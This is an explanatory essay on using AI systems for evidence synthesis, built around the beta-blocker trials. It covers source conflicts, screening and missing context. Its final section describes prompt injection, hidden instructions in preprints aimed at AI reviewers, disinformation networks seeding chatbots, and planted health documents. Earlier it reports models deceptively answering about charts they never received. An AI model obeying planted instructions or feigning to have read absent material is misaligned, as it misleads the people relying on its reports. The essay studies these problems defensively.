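The American College of Cardiology's *Beta-Blockers Failed to Reduce Death, MI or HF* (2025) lists how many patients with an ejection fraction of 50% or above came from each trial. Of the 5,574 patients in BETAMI and DANBLOCK, 4,718 were in this group, which leaves about 856 (15%) in the lower range. REBOOT can therefore have supplied at most 1,029 of the 1,885 patients in the pooled analysis of that lower range, or about 12% of its own patients. If beta-blockers worked exactly as the pooled analyses suggest, the difference between 15% and 12% would change a trial's hazard ratio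 by only about 0.01.

Pumping function may explain why different patients need different advice, but it explains very little of the gap between the two trials. The choice of outcome is a more likely explanation. *The prognostic impact of beta blockers in ischemic heart failure* points out that BETAMI-DANBLOCK counted a wider range of events, including unplanned procedures to reopen an artery. Doctors decide whether to do these procedures, and they knew which patients were on the drugs. Jernberg, who worked on REDUCE-AMI and one of the pooled analyses, thinks the lack of blinding is unlikely to have affected the main outcomes much. That argument is convincing for deaths but less so for procedures.

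The systematic review also mentions that use of statins and other protective drugs was 10–30% lower in BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which may have increased the benefit of beta-blockers. It also cites the trial's higher event rate, but a broader outcome produces more events by itself. Chance could explain some of the remaining gap.

### What to report at each stage

An AI system asked about these patients at different times should have given different answers.

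| Date | New evidence | Ejection fraction 50% or above | Ejection fraction 40–49% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2024 | REDUCE-AMI | One large modern trial found no benefit; support for the drugs comes mostly from older trials | REDUCE-AMI did not include these patients |
| End of August 2025 | REBOOT, BETAMI-DANBLOCK and the pooled analysis for 40–49% | Two large trials disagree, and they used different outcomes and mixed both patient groups | Fewer events with beta-blockers, in 1,885 patients |
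| November 2025 | The pooled analysis for 50% or above | No benefit found in 17,801 patients; the interval runs from a 13% reduction to a 7% increase | As in August |

"No benefit found" is a safer summary of the November analysis than "no effect", because a modest reduction in heart attacks is still possible. In that analysis, 360 patients on beta-blockers and 407 patients not on them had another heart attack, a hazard ratio of 0.89 (0.77 to 1.03). The hazard ratio for death was 1.04 (0.89 to 1.21).

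A report should also grade how certain its findings are. Most health reviewers use GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually at low. Reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence (for instance, from patients unlike those the report covers), imprecise estimates or signs that studies went unpublished.

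Inconsistency between studies should lower the rating only if it is unexplained. If a credible subgroup difference explains it, reviewers rate each group separately. At the end of August 2025, the conflict between the two big trials was a good reason to mark down the evidence for patients with normal hearts. By November, a panel could reasonably have stopped marking it down for inconsistency, while still marking down the result for the 40–49% group as imprecise because it comes from fewer than 2,000 patients.

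### Types of conflict

Outside medicine, few fields have such formal rules. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) sorts disagreements between web sources into types and sets out how a system should respond to each. Its dataset has 458 queries with about nine Google results each. Two annotators labelled every query and discussed their differences, and a third reviewed the result. The percentages below show how often Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, gave the right kind of response.

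| Type | Queries | Right response | Plain prompt | Model predicts the type first | Model is told the type |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly, without adding doubt | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers, without presenting them as a debate | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Conflicting opinions or research outcomes | 115 | Describe the disagreement neutrally | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |
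| Outdated information | 62 | Prefer the current source | 74.2% (with misinformation) | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the false source | Included above | Included above | Included above |

With a plain prompt, the model mishandled nearly two thirds of the real disagreements, usually by giving only one view or strongly favouring one. Its sentences were still well supported, with a grounding score of 96.2% across all queries, so checking citations would have missed most of this problem.

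Asking the model to predict the type of conflict first doubled its score on real disagreements. It also made the model slightly worse when there was no conflict, so the extra step can create unwarranted doubt. Predicting the type is difficult. The five models tested chose the right type for 53.1% to 65.3% of queries, while always answering "no conflict" would have scored 35%. A judge model graded the responses, and its grades matched human grades on 89 of 100. Only five cases involved misinformation, which is too few to support conclusions about false sources.

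For evidence synthesis, the main weakness of this taxonomy is that it groups opinions with research results. A neutral summary is reasonable for questions such as whether people are fundamentally good. But if a large trial and a small observational study disagree about a drug, a neutral summary gives the weaker study too much credit. The right type for a conflict can also change as evidence comes in. REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK looked like conflicting research in August 2025, but part of the answer is now complementary because the pooled analyses give a separate finding for each range of ejection fraction.

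### Systems that handle conflicts

One approach has several copies of a model debate. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) gives each retrieved document to a separate agent, which answers the question from that document alone. Another agent, the aggregator, writes a combined answer with an explanation. The document agents read it and can revise their answers. This repeats until no agent changes its answer, for up to three rounds.

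They tested this on RAMDocs, a set of 500 ambiguous questions with about 5.5 documents each. For example, a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. Some documents were irrelevant, and in others the researchers had replaced the right answer with a wrong one. A response counted as correct only if it contained every valid answer and none of the substituted wrong ones.

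Compared with putting all the documents in one prompt, debate between agents assigned one document each raised the score from 32.6% to 34.4% for Llama 3.3 70B, from 20.6% to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 25% to 28% for GPT-4o-mini. The best combination still failed on about two thirds of the questions. In a separate test where two answers were valid, the single-prompt method did worse as more documents supported one of them, because it tended to drop the other. Debate reduced this effect. However, giving each document its own agent means a blog post gets as much representation as a trial, and the method doesn't correct for this.

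ConflictRAG does try to rank its sources. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictRAG*, describe three steps before the system writes its answer:

1. A small classifier compares each pair of documents and passes uncertain pairs to a language model.
2. The system labels each conflict as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion.
3. It chooses the most credible source for a factual conflict, the latest source for a temporal one and presents every view for a conflict of opinion.

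On questions where GPT-4o had inserted contradictions, the detector caught 85.6% of conflicts, and 92.1% of its flags were correct, for an F1 score of 88.7%. On naturally ambiguous questions, F1 fell to 83.4%. The system's answers were correct 5.3 to 6.1 percentage points more often than those of the best competing method. The judge model seems to have been biased toward the system's structured format, and correcting for this reduced the gain to 3.1 to 3.7 points. Opinion conflicts were the hardest, with 60.4% of answers correct, compared with 73.8% for factual conflicts.

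ConflictRAG chooses between sources by scoring them on authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other documents. It gives more weight to criteria whose scores vary more, but scores can vary a lot without reliably showing which source is right. It also doesn't score study design or sample size. REBOOT and BETAMI-DANBLOCK appeared in the same journal in the same year, so authority and recency, the two criteria with the most weight, couldn't distinguish between them.

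EvidentialRAG can also decline to answer. In the method that Hossain, Shayoni and Mridha (2026) describe in *EVIDENTIALRAG*, a small model reads each passage and gives an evidence score eⱼ to each of M possible answers. With S = M + Σeⱼ, the passage's belief in an answer is eⱼ/S and its uncertainty is M/S. For two passages *a* and *b*, the combined uncertainty is

U = uₐ × u_b + 0.6 × K,

where K adds up the products of their beliefs in different answers. The system answers directly if U is below 0.35, explains the disagreement if U is between 0.35 and 0.65, and otherwise abstains.

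Suppose one passage reports a benefit from beta-blockers, another reports none, and each has a belief of 0.8 in its answer and an uncertainty of 0.2. K is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and U is 0.04 + 0.384 = 0.42, so the system explains the disagreement, as it should. If a third passage also reports no benefit, U falls to 0.22 under the published formula and the system answers that there is no benefit. The third passage could be a news story about a trial the system had already counted. The result also depends on the order in which the system combines the passages. If it combines the two "no benefit" passages first, U is 0.47 and it explains the disagreement.

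On a set of questions with ambiguous evidence, Hossain and colleagues' system hallucinated in 34.8% of responses, compared with 45.3% for an earlier method called Corrective RAG. It acknowledged and explained 51.2% of conflicts, compared with 35.2% for Corrective RAG. It also abstained more often (39.2% of cases versus 25.1%), which could explain some of the improvement. But with looser thresholds it abstained in only 28.4% of cases and hallucinated in 32.1%, so abstention probably isn't the main reason. The larger problem for evidence synthesis, which Hossain and colleagues acknowledge, is that the system treats all passages as equally reliable.

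### Do models agree with the reviewers?

These tests mostly use general-knowledge questions. MedEvidence, a test introduced in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025), is closer to real evidence synthesis. Its 284 questions come from 100 Cochrane reviews. Models receive the studies behind each conclusion, some in full and others as abstracts, and classify the outcome as higher, lower or no different with the treatment, the effect as uncertain, or the data as insufficient.

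The best of 24 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4% of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4%. Models did worst when the reviewers had called the effect uncertain, because the models tended to give a definite answer. Instructions to consider study design and grade the evidence didn't fix this. These models are all old now, and newer ones may do better.

Polzak and colleagues also conclude that models struggle to be sceptical of individual studies. DeepSeek V3 scored 92.45% when every study agreed with the review's conclusion, but 41.21% when none did. However, a study counted as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 itself reached the review's answer from that study alone. Part of the gap therefore comes from the test's design, because the 92.45% covers only questions that the model could already answer from each study by itself.

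Questions where no single study agrees with the review still matter, because several small trials can each be inconclusive but together show a clear benefit. In that case, a model that reads the trials one by one and takes the most common verdict will get the wrong answer. This is the counting error again, and the remedy is to have the model extract the effect from each trial and use statistics software to pool them.

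### One-sided reports

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited nine public search and research tools and looked at whether their answers mention both sides. Of the 303 questions, 168 were about contested issues. An answer counted as one-sided unless it contained at least one statement for and one against.

By this measure, 54.7% of answers from GPT-5's deep research mode were one-sided. The rate was 63.1% for both You.com's and Perplexity's deep research modes, 80.1% for Gemini's and 94.8% for Copilot's Think Deeper mode. The questions were often leading, such as one asking why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, so the test partly measures whether a system goes along with the user.

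The measure is crude. A long report in favour of a policy passes if it includes a single sentence against the policy, while an answer with no argument on either side counts as one-sided. Copilot and Gemini may often have given answers of the latter kind, since only about 13% and 12% of their statements were relevant to the question. An accurate answer can also fail if the evidence itself is one-sided. A better measure would check whether a report includes the strongest evidence against its conclusion.

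DeepTRACE also measured citation accuracy, the share of citations whose source supports the statement. The abstract gives a range of 40–80%, but the results table runs from 31.4% for GPT-5 with ordinary web search to 79.1% for GPT-5's deep research mode. Gemini's score is 50.3% in the table but 40.3% in the text. The judge model's verdicts on support correlated only moderately with human verdicts (0.62), so small differences between systems mean little.

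### Resolve the conflict or show it?

The argument for resolving conflicts is that a ministry has to make a decision. "Some studies find a benefit and others don't" is true of beta-blockers after a heart attack, but gives it little help in deciding. A list of every view also treats weak sources as equal to strong ones. The pooled study of mostly observational data that found lower mortality with beta-blockers would appear alongside the analysis of five randomised trials, and a reader might reasonably conclude that the experts are split.

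The argument against giving a single answer is that it can hide doubt, and the MedEvidence results suggest that models are too willing to give one. A minister who reads only "beta-blockers don't help" won't know that a trial with 5,574 patients found a benefit. If a later trial also finds a benefit, a change in the answer will look like a reversal, even though the evidence was already mixed.

A sensible compromise is to resolve a conflict only when the system can identify why the sources differ, and to include the explanation in the report. If one source is outdated or wrong, the report should use the other and note the problem. If several trials address the same question, it should give the pooled result with its interval, regardless of the individual results. If the disagreement remains unexplained, it should show both results with each study's design and size, and include which one the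 system rates as more reliable and why.

To make this possible, the system should record each source's population, outcome and result before it starts to write. A reviewer can then check that every result in the record is either in the report or has a stated reason for its absence. For beta-blockers, the final text might read:

> Five randomised trials in 17,801 patients whose hearts pump normally found no benefit from routine beta-blockers, although a reduction in events of up to 13% remains possible. Patients with an ejection fraction of 40–49% had fewer events on the drugs, but this result comes from only 1,885 people. One large trial, BETAMI-DANBLOCK, found a benefit in both groups combined, but it used a broader outcome than the pooled analyses.

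## Missing studies, missing text and missing qualifications

A report can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. Suppose that in September 2025 an AI system had found REDUCE-AMI and REBOOT but missed BETAMI-DANBLOCK, which reported a benefit from beta-blockers. It could have written, with accurate citations, that two large trials of beta-blockers found no benefit. A reader would have concluded that the recent trials all agreed.

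Missing context comes in three kinds. A study is missing if the search never found it or screening wrongly rejected it. Text is missing if the system had the right document but processed only part of it, for example because a paywall hid all but the abstract or a file upload failed. A qualification, such as the patients' age, the dose or the uncertainty of the result, is missing if the system read it but left it out.

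Missing context can lead to hallucination. A model may fill a gap with an invented number, or drop a qualification and make a claim broader than its source supports. An entailment check against the full text can catch these errors, but not an absent trial or an unreported side effect, because the report has no sentence about either to check.

### Studies that screening rejects

A single model usually keeps most eligible studies but also keeps many irrelevant ones. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* reanalysed earlier tests of single models and found that, on average, only 31% of the records they marked as relevant were relevant.

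The paper's alternative is to have three models label each record independently. If all three agree, software accepts the label; otherwise, a person decides. In six datasets of 132 to 2,499 records, the models agreed on 57% to 85% of records. On those records, sensitivity ranged from 85% to 100% and specificity from 72% to 100%.

These scores are better than those of a majority vote by the three models, but the comparison is misleading. Both methods give the same label whenever all three models agree. When the models disagree, a majority vote still labels the record, while the new method gives it to a person. The scores improved because these records, the hardest ones, were left out of the calculation. Giving them to a person is still a good idea, but it doesn't recover eligible studies that all three models reject.

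Models probably tend to miss the same eligible studies, perhaps because the abstracts leave out the detail that makes a study eligible. If three models each missed 10% of eligible studies independently, all three would miss only one in 1,000. But in a dataset of 1,998 records about measles, the models wrongly rejected 12% of the eligible studies on which they agreed. The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may miss fewer studies, but their errors could still overlap.

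To guard against this, the workflow has people screen 10% to 20% of the records before the team relies on the models' labels. If the models don't meet a threshold the team set in advance, the team goes back to screening by hand. However, a sample of this size may contain too few eligible studies to estimate sensitivity precisely. If it contains 40 and the models keep 39, the measured sensitivity is 97.5%, but the 95% confidence interval extends down to about 87%.

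None of this helps with studies the search never returned. A simple check is to list the eligible studies from earlier reviews and count how many the new search found. If some are absent, the query needs changing. Finding them all doesn't prove the search is complete, because the list has no recent studies and may lack the same obscure ones that the search missed.

### When to stop screening

Some screening tools rank records by how likely they are to be relevant, so that people can read from the top and stop early. A common rule is to stop after a set number of irrelevant records in a row, such as 200. This is easy to apply, but it can miss a group of eligible studies if they are unusual and the tool has ranked them near the bottom. A better rule also has people check a random sample of the unread records.

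The results of such a sample are easy to misread. Suppose a review has included 50 studies and the system has rejected 10,000 records. A reviewer reads 300 of the rejected records, chosen at random, and finds nothing relevant. The system could still have missed a large number of relevant studies.

The sample covers 3% of the rejected records, so each missed study has a 97% chance of not being in it. If *M* eligible studies remain, the chance that the sample contains none of them is about

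0.97^*M*.

This probability is still 5% when *M* is 98, so at the usual 95% confidence level, the sample can't rule out that the system missed 98 studies. (As a shortcut, dividing 3 by the sample size gives 3/300, or 1%, which is 100 of the 10,000 records.) With 98 missing, the 50 included studies would be only 34% of the 148 eligible ones. At that confidence level, the sample therefore shows only that the review found at least about a third of the relevant studies.

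The true number is probably much lower. If the same system had a sensitivity of 95% in earlier tests on similar reviews, the best guess would be that it missed two or three studies. But confidence in that estimate would come mostly from those tests, not from the 300 records.

To rule out more than *m* missed studies among *N* rejected records, a reviewer has to read about

*n* = *N* × (1 − 0.05^(1/(*m* + 1)))

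records and find nothing relevant. For the review with 50 included studies, this gives:

| Guaranteed sensitivity | Missed studies still possible | Rejected records to read |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 34% | 98 | 300 |
| 50% | 50 | 570 |
| 80% | 12 | 2,060 |
| 90% | 5 | 3,930 |
| 95% | 2 | 6,320 |

A guarantee of 95% would mean reading nearly two thirds of the rejected records, which would undo much of the work automation saves. Most teams will have to accept a weaker guarantee and combine it with evidence from earlier tests. In either case, the report should give the sample size and how many studies could still have been missed, because "we checked 300 rejected records and found no errors" wrongly suggests that none were.

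The calculation also assumes that the reviewer recognises every eligible study in the sample. If the sample contains one eligible study, the best estimate is that about 33 remain among the 10,000, and the team should revise the screening prompt and run it again.

Reading the rejected records that the model rated closest to relevant will usually find more missed studies per hour than reading a random sample. But these records aren't representative of the other rejected records, so they can't support the guarantee. It makes sense to read them first and then randomly sample the rest.

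### Text that never reached the model

A model may write about a document it never received. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test of this that used questions about charts from the CharXiv benchmark. The testers removed all the images and measured how often the model responded deceptively, for instance by answering as though it had seen the chart. The rate was 87% for o3, an earlier model, and 9% for gpt-5-thinking. When the testers broke the browsing tools that a model needed to answer a question, the rates were 61% and 11%.

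OpenAI attributes the improvement to training. It gave the model tasks that were partly or entirely impossible, for example by disabling tools or deleting important content from the request, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The missing-image and broken-tool tests closely resemble this training. On *AbstentionBench* (2025), a broader set of unanswerable questions, the new model declined to answer in 53% of the cases where it should have, compared with 44% for o3. The training seems to have carried over only partly to other kinds of missing information.

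The improvement didn't last either. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 attempted to answer 88.8% of the missing-image questions when the prompt had strict output requirements, such as giving only an integer, compared with 34.3% for GPT-5.1. OpenAI partly blames the format, because a model that may only output an integer can't explain that the image is missing. However, GPT-5.2 still answered 54% under lenient requirements, compared with 34.1% for GPT-5.1, so the format can't fully explain the increase.

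OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 asks for context much less often than GPT-5.2 on health questions and does worse when information may be missing. OpenAI's launch announcement for GPT-6 Astra, the company's current flagship, says the model asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but this is a description, not a test result.

The GPT-5.2 result matters for data extraction because a form that requires a number in every cell creates the same conflict between following the format and admitting a gap. Each cell should therefore also allow "not reported", which is a fact about the study that reviewers may take into account when they appraise it, and "could not read", which means that someone needs to get a better copy.

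The more reliable control is a log of what the system actually read. Ordinary software should write it, since a model that describes an absent chart may also claim to have read an absent paper. For each document, the software records what it requested, what arrived and which parts it passed to the model. An invented log might look like this:

| Document | What arrived | What the model received | What the report may use it for |
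| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trial A | Full text, 14 pages | All 14 pages | Any finding in the paper |
| Trial B | Abstract only, because of a paywall | The abstract | The main result, marked "abstract only" |
| Trial C | Full text, 60 pages | The first 40 pages | Nothing that depends on the last 20 pages, which include the table of side effects |
| Trial D | A scanned file with no readable text | Nothing | Nothing until someone supplies a readable copy |

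Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, calls such records "ingestion receipts". The essay is credited to the AI model Claude, so it is better treated as a proposal than as evidence. Still, it plausibly attributes the problem to uploads that fail without an error message, which give the model no direct sign that anything is missing.

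A log of the text the model received doesn't show whether the model used that text, and the log helps only if someone reads it. Software should therefore block any claim about a section the model didn't receive, and the final report should list the studies the team could use only in part.

### Does the text contain an answer?

A complete document may still not contain the answer to a question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed testing whether the context is sufficient, meaning that the retrieved passages contain the information needed for a plausible, definite answer. For example, a passage that gives only "Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because he could live in Paris, Texas. Adding a passage about his train journey from Paris to Marseille would make the context sufficient.

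A sufficient-context check needs only the question and the passages, so the system can run it before writing anything, whereas an entailment check needs a finished claim to compare with the source. If the context is insufficient, the system can search again, fetch the full text or decline to answer.

In their test, Gemini 1.5 Pro labelled 115 pairs of questions and passages as having sufficient or insufficient context, with 93% accuracy. The published rates imply that it wrongly accepted 4 of the 53 pairs with insufficient context and wrongly rejected 4 of the 62 with sufficient context. That is good for an old model, but the questions tested general knowledge and the set was small.

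Context can meet this definition even when relevant studies are missing, which is a serious limitation for evidence synthesis. REBOOT's trial report alone would be sufficient context for the question of whether beta-blockers help after a heart attack, because it contains a definite answer. The check would pass even if BETAMI-DANBLOCK were missing. Contradictory passages can also count as insufficient, even though a good synthesis would report the conflict. The check works better on narrow extraction questions, such as whether a paper gives the number of deaths in each group.

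Joren and colleagues also found that models were less likely to decline to answer when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro declined 100% and 18.6%. Some of this drop is desirable, since the documents answered many of the questions. But when the documents were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of declining. These models are long out of date, so the result is mainly a reason to test newer systems with incomplete documents.

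### The cost of declining too often

A system can avoid every wrong answer by declining every question. To choose between a system that often declines and one that rarely does, a ministry has to decide how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

The GPT-5 system card reports results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that models answered without web access. OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer only about 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined about 52%, and its wrong answers fell to 26% while its correct answers fell only slightly, to 22%.

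Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point, a gap is worth 0 and a wrong answer costs *c* points. Answering then pays only if the probability of being right is greater than

*c* / (1 + *c*).

If, compared with leaving a death rate blank, a wrong figure does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right. If a wrong figure is no worse than a blank, the system should always guess. Benchmarks that count only correct answers create this incentive to guess.

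Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly even when the context was insufficient, partly from memory and partly by guessing. Declining all of those questions would lose the correct answers too, so they combined the sufficient-context label with the model's own confidence and declined only when the combined score was low. This raised the proportion of given answers that were correct by 2% to 10%. Losing some correct answers matters less in a policy report, because a ministry has little use for a correct answer without a source.

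Frequent declining also doesn't show that a system recognises gaps. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions, one with the correct answer among the options and one without it. Models could decline to answer in both versions. When the correct answer was available, the share of questions declined ranged from 0% to 63% across models. Removing the correct answer raised that share by only 5.05 percentage points on average.

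Models can also look better than they are when they are tested on questions without the background that ministries usually include in their requests. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), ten models correctly declined 57.4% of unanswerable questions when they received only the question. This fell to 50.9% when the question opened with a realistic scenario, while attempts at answerable questions hardly changed. One likely reason is that the scenario led the search to passages that were on topic but didn't contain the answer.

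Tests differ in what they count as declining to answer. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) includes responses that express uncertainty, ask for clarification or point out missing context. It separately measures whether the model detected that something was missing, because a model can detect a gap and answer anyway.

An evidence report can usually answer at least part of a question when some text is missing. For example, it can give the pooled result for deaths and state that two of the five trials had no readable data on side effects. The team should not leave those two trials out altogether, because that would turn missing text into missing studies and would bias the result if paywalled trials differ from free ones. A person should therefore try to get the full text before the team gives up on a study.

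### Qualifications lost in summaries

The system may find the right study and read all of it but still omit something important from its summary. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes: turning a result about the study's participants into a general statement, changing the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into a recommendation.

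One abstract was about dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. LLaMA 3.3 70B summarised it by calling the drug an effective and safe option for improving blood sugar control in young people with type 2 diabetes. The original conclusion was much narrower:

| Field | Original conclusion | Summary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Population | Youths with type 2 diabetes, with or without metformin or basal insulin | Youths with type 2 diabetes |
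| Intervention | 0.75 or 1.5 mg once a week | No dose |
| Comparator | Placebo | None given |
| Duration | 26 weeks | None given |
| Outcomes | Better blood sugar control, no effect on body mass index | Better blood sugar control |

Peters and Chin-Yee found broad conclusions in 20% of 100 medical abstracts, 65% of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them and 89% of LLaMA 3.3's. Summaries from the Claude models didn't differ significantly from the originals. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models' summaries of full articles with summaries that experts had written for a medical journal's news service. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of a broad conclusion (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70).

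The paper describes an odds ratio of 4.85 as "nearly five times more likely", but an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 30% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, this odds ratio would mean that about 68% of the models' summaries did, a little over twice the experts' rate.

Many of the changes are also minor. One abstract reported that caffeinated coffee "did not result in" more premature heartbeats, and the summary put this in the present tense, which would mislead few readers. Recommendations that weren't in the original are more worrying, but they appeared in only 0.5% to 5% of the summaries from the four older models, depending on the model and prompt. The rates of 65% and 89% therefore shouldn't be read as rates of dangerous errors. But the test didn't count every omitted dose or side effect, so it could also have missed some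 serious omissions.

Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better with this prompt. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the output is, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds by 76%. Peters and Chin-Yee also suggest making models write in the past tense. This would automatically improve the models' scores, but a sentence in the past tense can still leave out qualifications such as the dose.

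A more direct control is a set of fixed fields that stay with each finding from extraction to the final report. The five parts of a review question are a good basis for these fields if, as in Tu and colleagues' definitions, the population includes age and severity and the intervention includes dose, frequency and duration. A policy report also needs the result with its confidence interval, the certainty rating, any harms and the passage that supports each entry.

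The system fills in the fields of each finding's record from the paper's full text. Later agents can add to the record but can't rewrite or shorten it, so a lead agent that never sees the paper still receives the dose and the patient group. Before release, software compares each sentence about a finding with its record and flags any field that the sentence leaves out. The writer then has to restore the detail or explain the omission.

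A summary for a minister would be unreadable if each result came with the dose, follow-up period and list of other medicines. A reasonable rule is to keep a qualification in the main text if removing it could change who gets the treatment, how they get it or how confident the reader should be in the result. The rest can go in a table next to the text. For dulaglutide, the age group and the 26-week limit should stay in the sentence because a ministry deciding whether to fund long-term treatment needs both.

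Fixed fields preserve only the details that someone thought to include, so a record may omit that a trial stopped early or that many patients in the comparison group started taking the drug. The record should also have an open field for anything else that limits the result. Someone who has read the paper should fill in this field for the studies that the main conclusion depends on.

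## Documents written to mislead the system

An adversarial input is a document that someone wrote or altered to steer the AI system that reads it. Someone can use one to deliberately cause any of the errors described so far.

Adversarial inputs differ from other bad sources because someone wrote them to mislead the system. A misreported number can be an honest mistake, an old guideline left online is merely outdated, and a drug company's brochure is ordinary advocacy, since it tries to persuade people who can see who wrote it. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, similarly distinguishes false stories that reach AI systems incidentally, after spreading across the web, from deliberate attempts to corrupt those systems. Intent is often impossible to prove, so the controls can't depend on proving it.

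Adversarial text can contain instructions for the model or false evidence. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* calls the first type prompt injection and defines it as input that a model interprets as instructions rather than data. A model can repeat false evidence, such as an invented trial result, even if it treats the document purely as data.

*Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* tested attacks that adapted their instructions to the patient's situation and attacks that used fabricated guidelines and meta-analyses. Attacks succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients, but the rate may be different for literature searches.

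### A page on which every sentence is true

Suppose a manufacturer of beta-blockers publishes a page that answers common questions about heart attacks, and designs it so that AI search tools will find and quote it. The page correctly reports that BETAMI-DANBLOCK found a benefit, but doesn't mention REBOOT or the pooled analyses. A system that relies on this page will overstate the case for the drugs.

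*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an attacker who wants their own product to appear in an AI-generated search answer. That goal alone doesn't show that a page is meant to mislead, because hospitals and ministries also want search tools to find their pages. A better test is whether the page depends on something its author would hide from a human reader, such as invisible text or copies of the page presented as independent sources.

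If a manufacturer's page contains nothing written to mislead the system, it is advocacy, and a report that relies on it lacks context. The system should label the page as coming from an interested party, use it only to find trials, and take their results from the trial reports.

### Documented cases

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported that researchers had hidden instructions in arXiv preprints, using white or microscopic text, to get favourable reviews from AI systems. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, used keyword searches and found 18 such papers on arXiv but none on bioRxiv, medRxiv, SSRN or PsyArXiv. The count of 18 is a lower bound because authors could have removed the text before posting their papers, and a keyword search finds only the wording it includes.

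Some people defended the hidden text as a trap for reviewers who break the rules on AI use. Lin rejects this defence because a trap doesn't need to favour the author, and all of these instructions did. In Lin's tests, the instructions had no effect when the user explicitly asked for criticism. The instructions targeted peer reviewers, but a system that collects evidence may read the same files.

The "Pravda network" is a large group of websites that republish pro-Russian claims. NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, says the network aims to influence chatbots rather than sway people directly, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). The researchers who named this tactic "LLM grooming" are more cautious, and call it only a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda,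 aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

NewsGuard reported that chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises this figure, partly because NewsGuard didn't publish all its prompts and mixed claims the chatbots repeated with claims they had flagged as disinformation. The paper tested four chatbots with 13 prompts, repeatedly and from two countries. Of 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited the network. All 34 answers that cited the network were responses to the ten prompts about obscure claims. The other three prompts were about widely debunked claims.

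The paper attributes these citations to data voids (topics with few reliable sources) rather than to manipulation. But both explanations can be true, since someone may fill a void on purpose. Ministries often ask narrow questions on which there is little good evidence, so the 5% average may understate their risk.

### One planted document in a health answer

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence*, Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues (2025) gave models one document at a time and asked them health questions with established answers. The table shows how often the models correctly answered 27 neutrally worded questions about general health.

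| Document in the prompt | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 88.9% | 81.6% |
| Helpful | 98.2% | 98.7% |
| Harmful, written by a person | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Helpful, with its facts reversed by a model | 34.5% | 37.1% |
| Written by a model to support the wrong answer | 4.4% | 2.6% |

Misleading documents had less effect on answers to questions about COVID-19, but GPT-5 still got only 31.1% of these questions right with the last type of document. Adding one helpful document gave only partial protection. On general health questions worded to favour the correct answer, it raised GPT-4.1's score from 1.7% to 39.1% or 45.0%, depending on the order of the documents.

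Amirshahi and colleagues also had software rank passages from the whole collection, and about 94% of the top ten were adversarial. This is partly because the test included six adversarial versions of each helpful document, so about 77% of the collection was adversarial before any ranking.

### Keeping documents from giving instructions

The first defence is to treat retrieved text as data. The system should take instructions only from the user's request and the review's protocol, and the prompt should mark everything else as material to analyse. This is worth doing, but the model may still follow instructions in the marked text.

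A warning in the prompt can make a model more likely to endorse false claims. Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, told a small Llama model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. With one planted passage, the warning raised the share of answers that endorsed the passage's false claim from 35% to 61% on one set of questions and from 42% to 55% on another. These passages contained false evidence rather than instructions, but the result is a good reason not to rely on a warning in the prompt.

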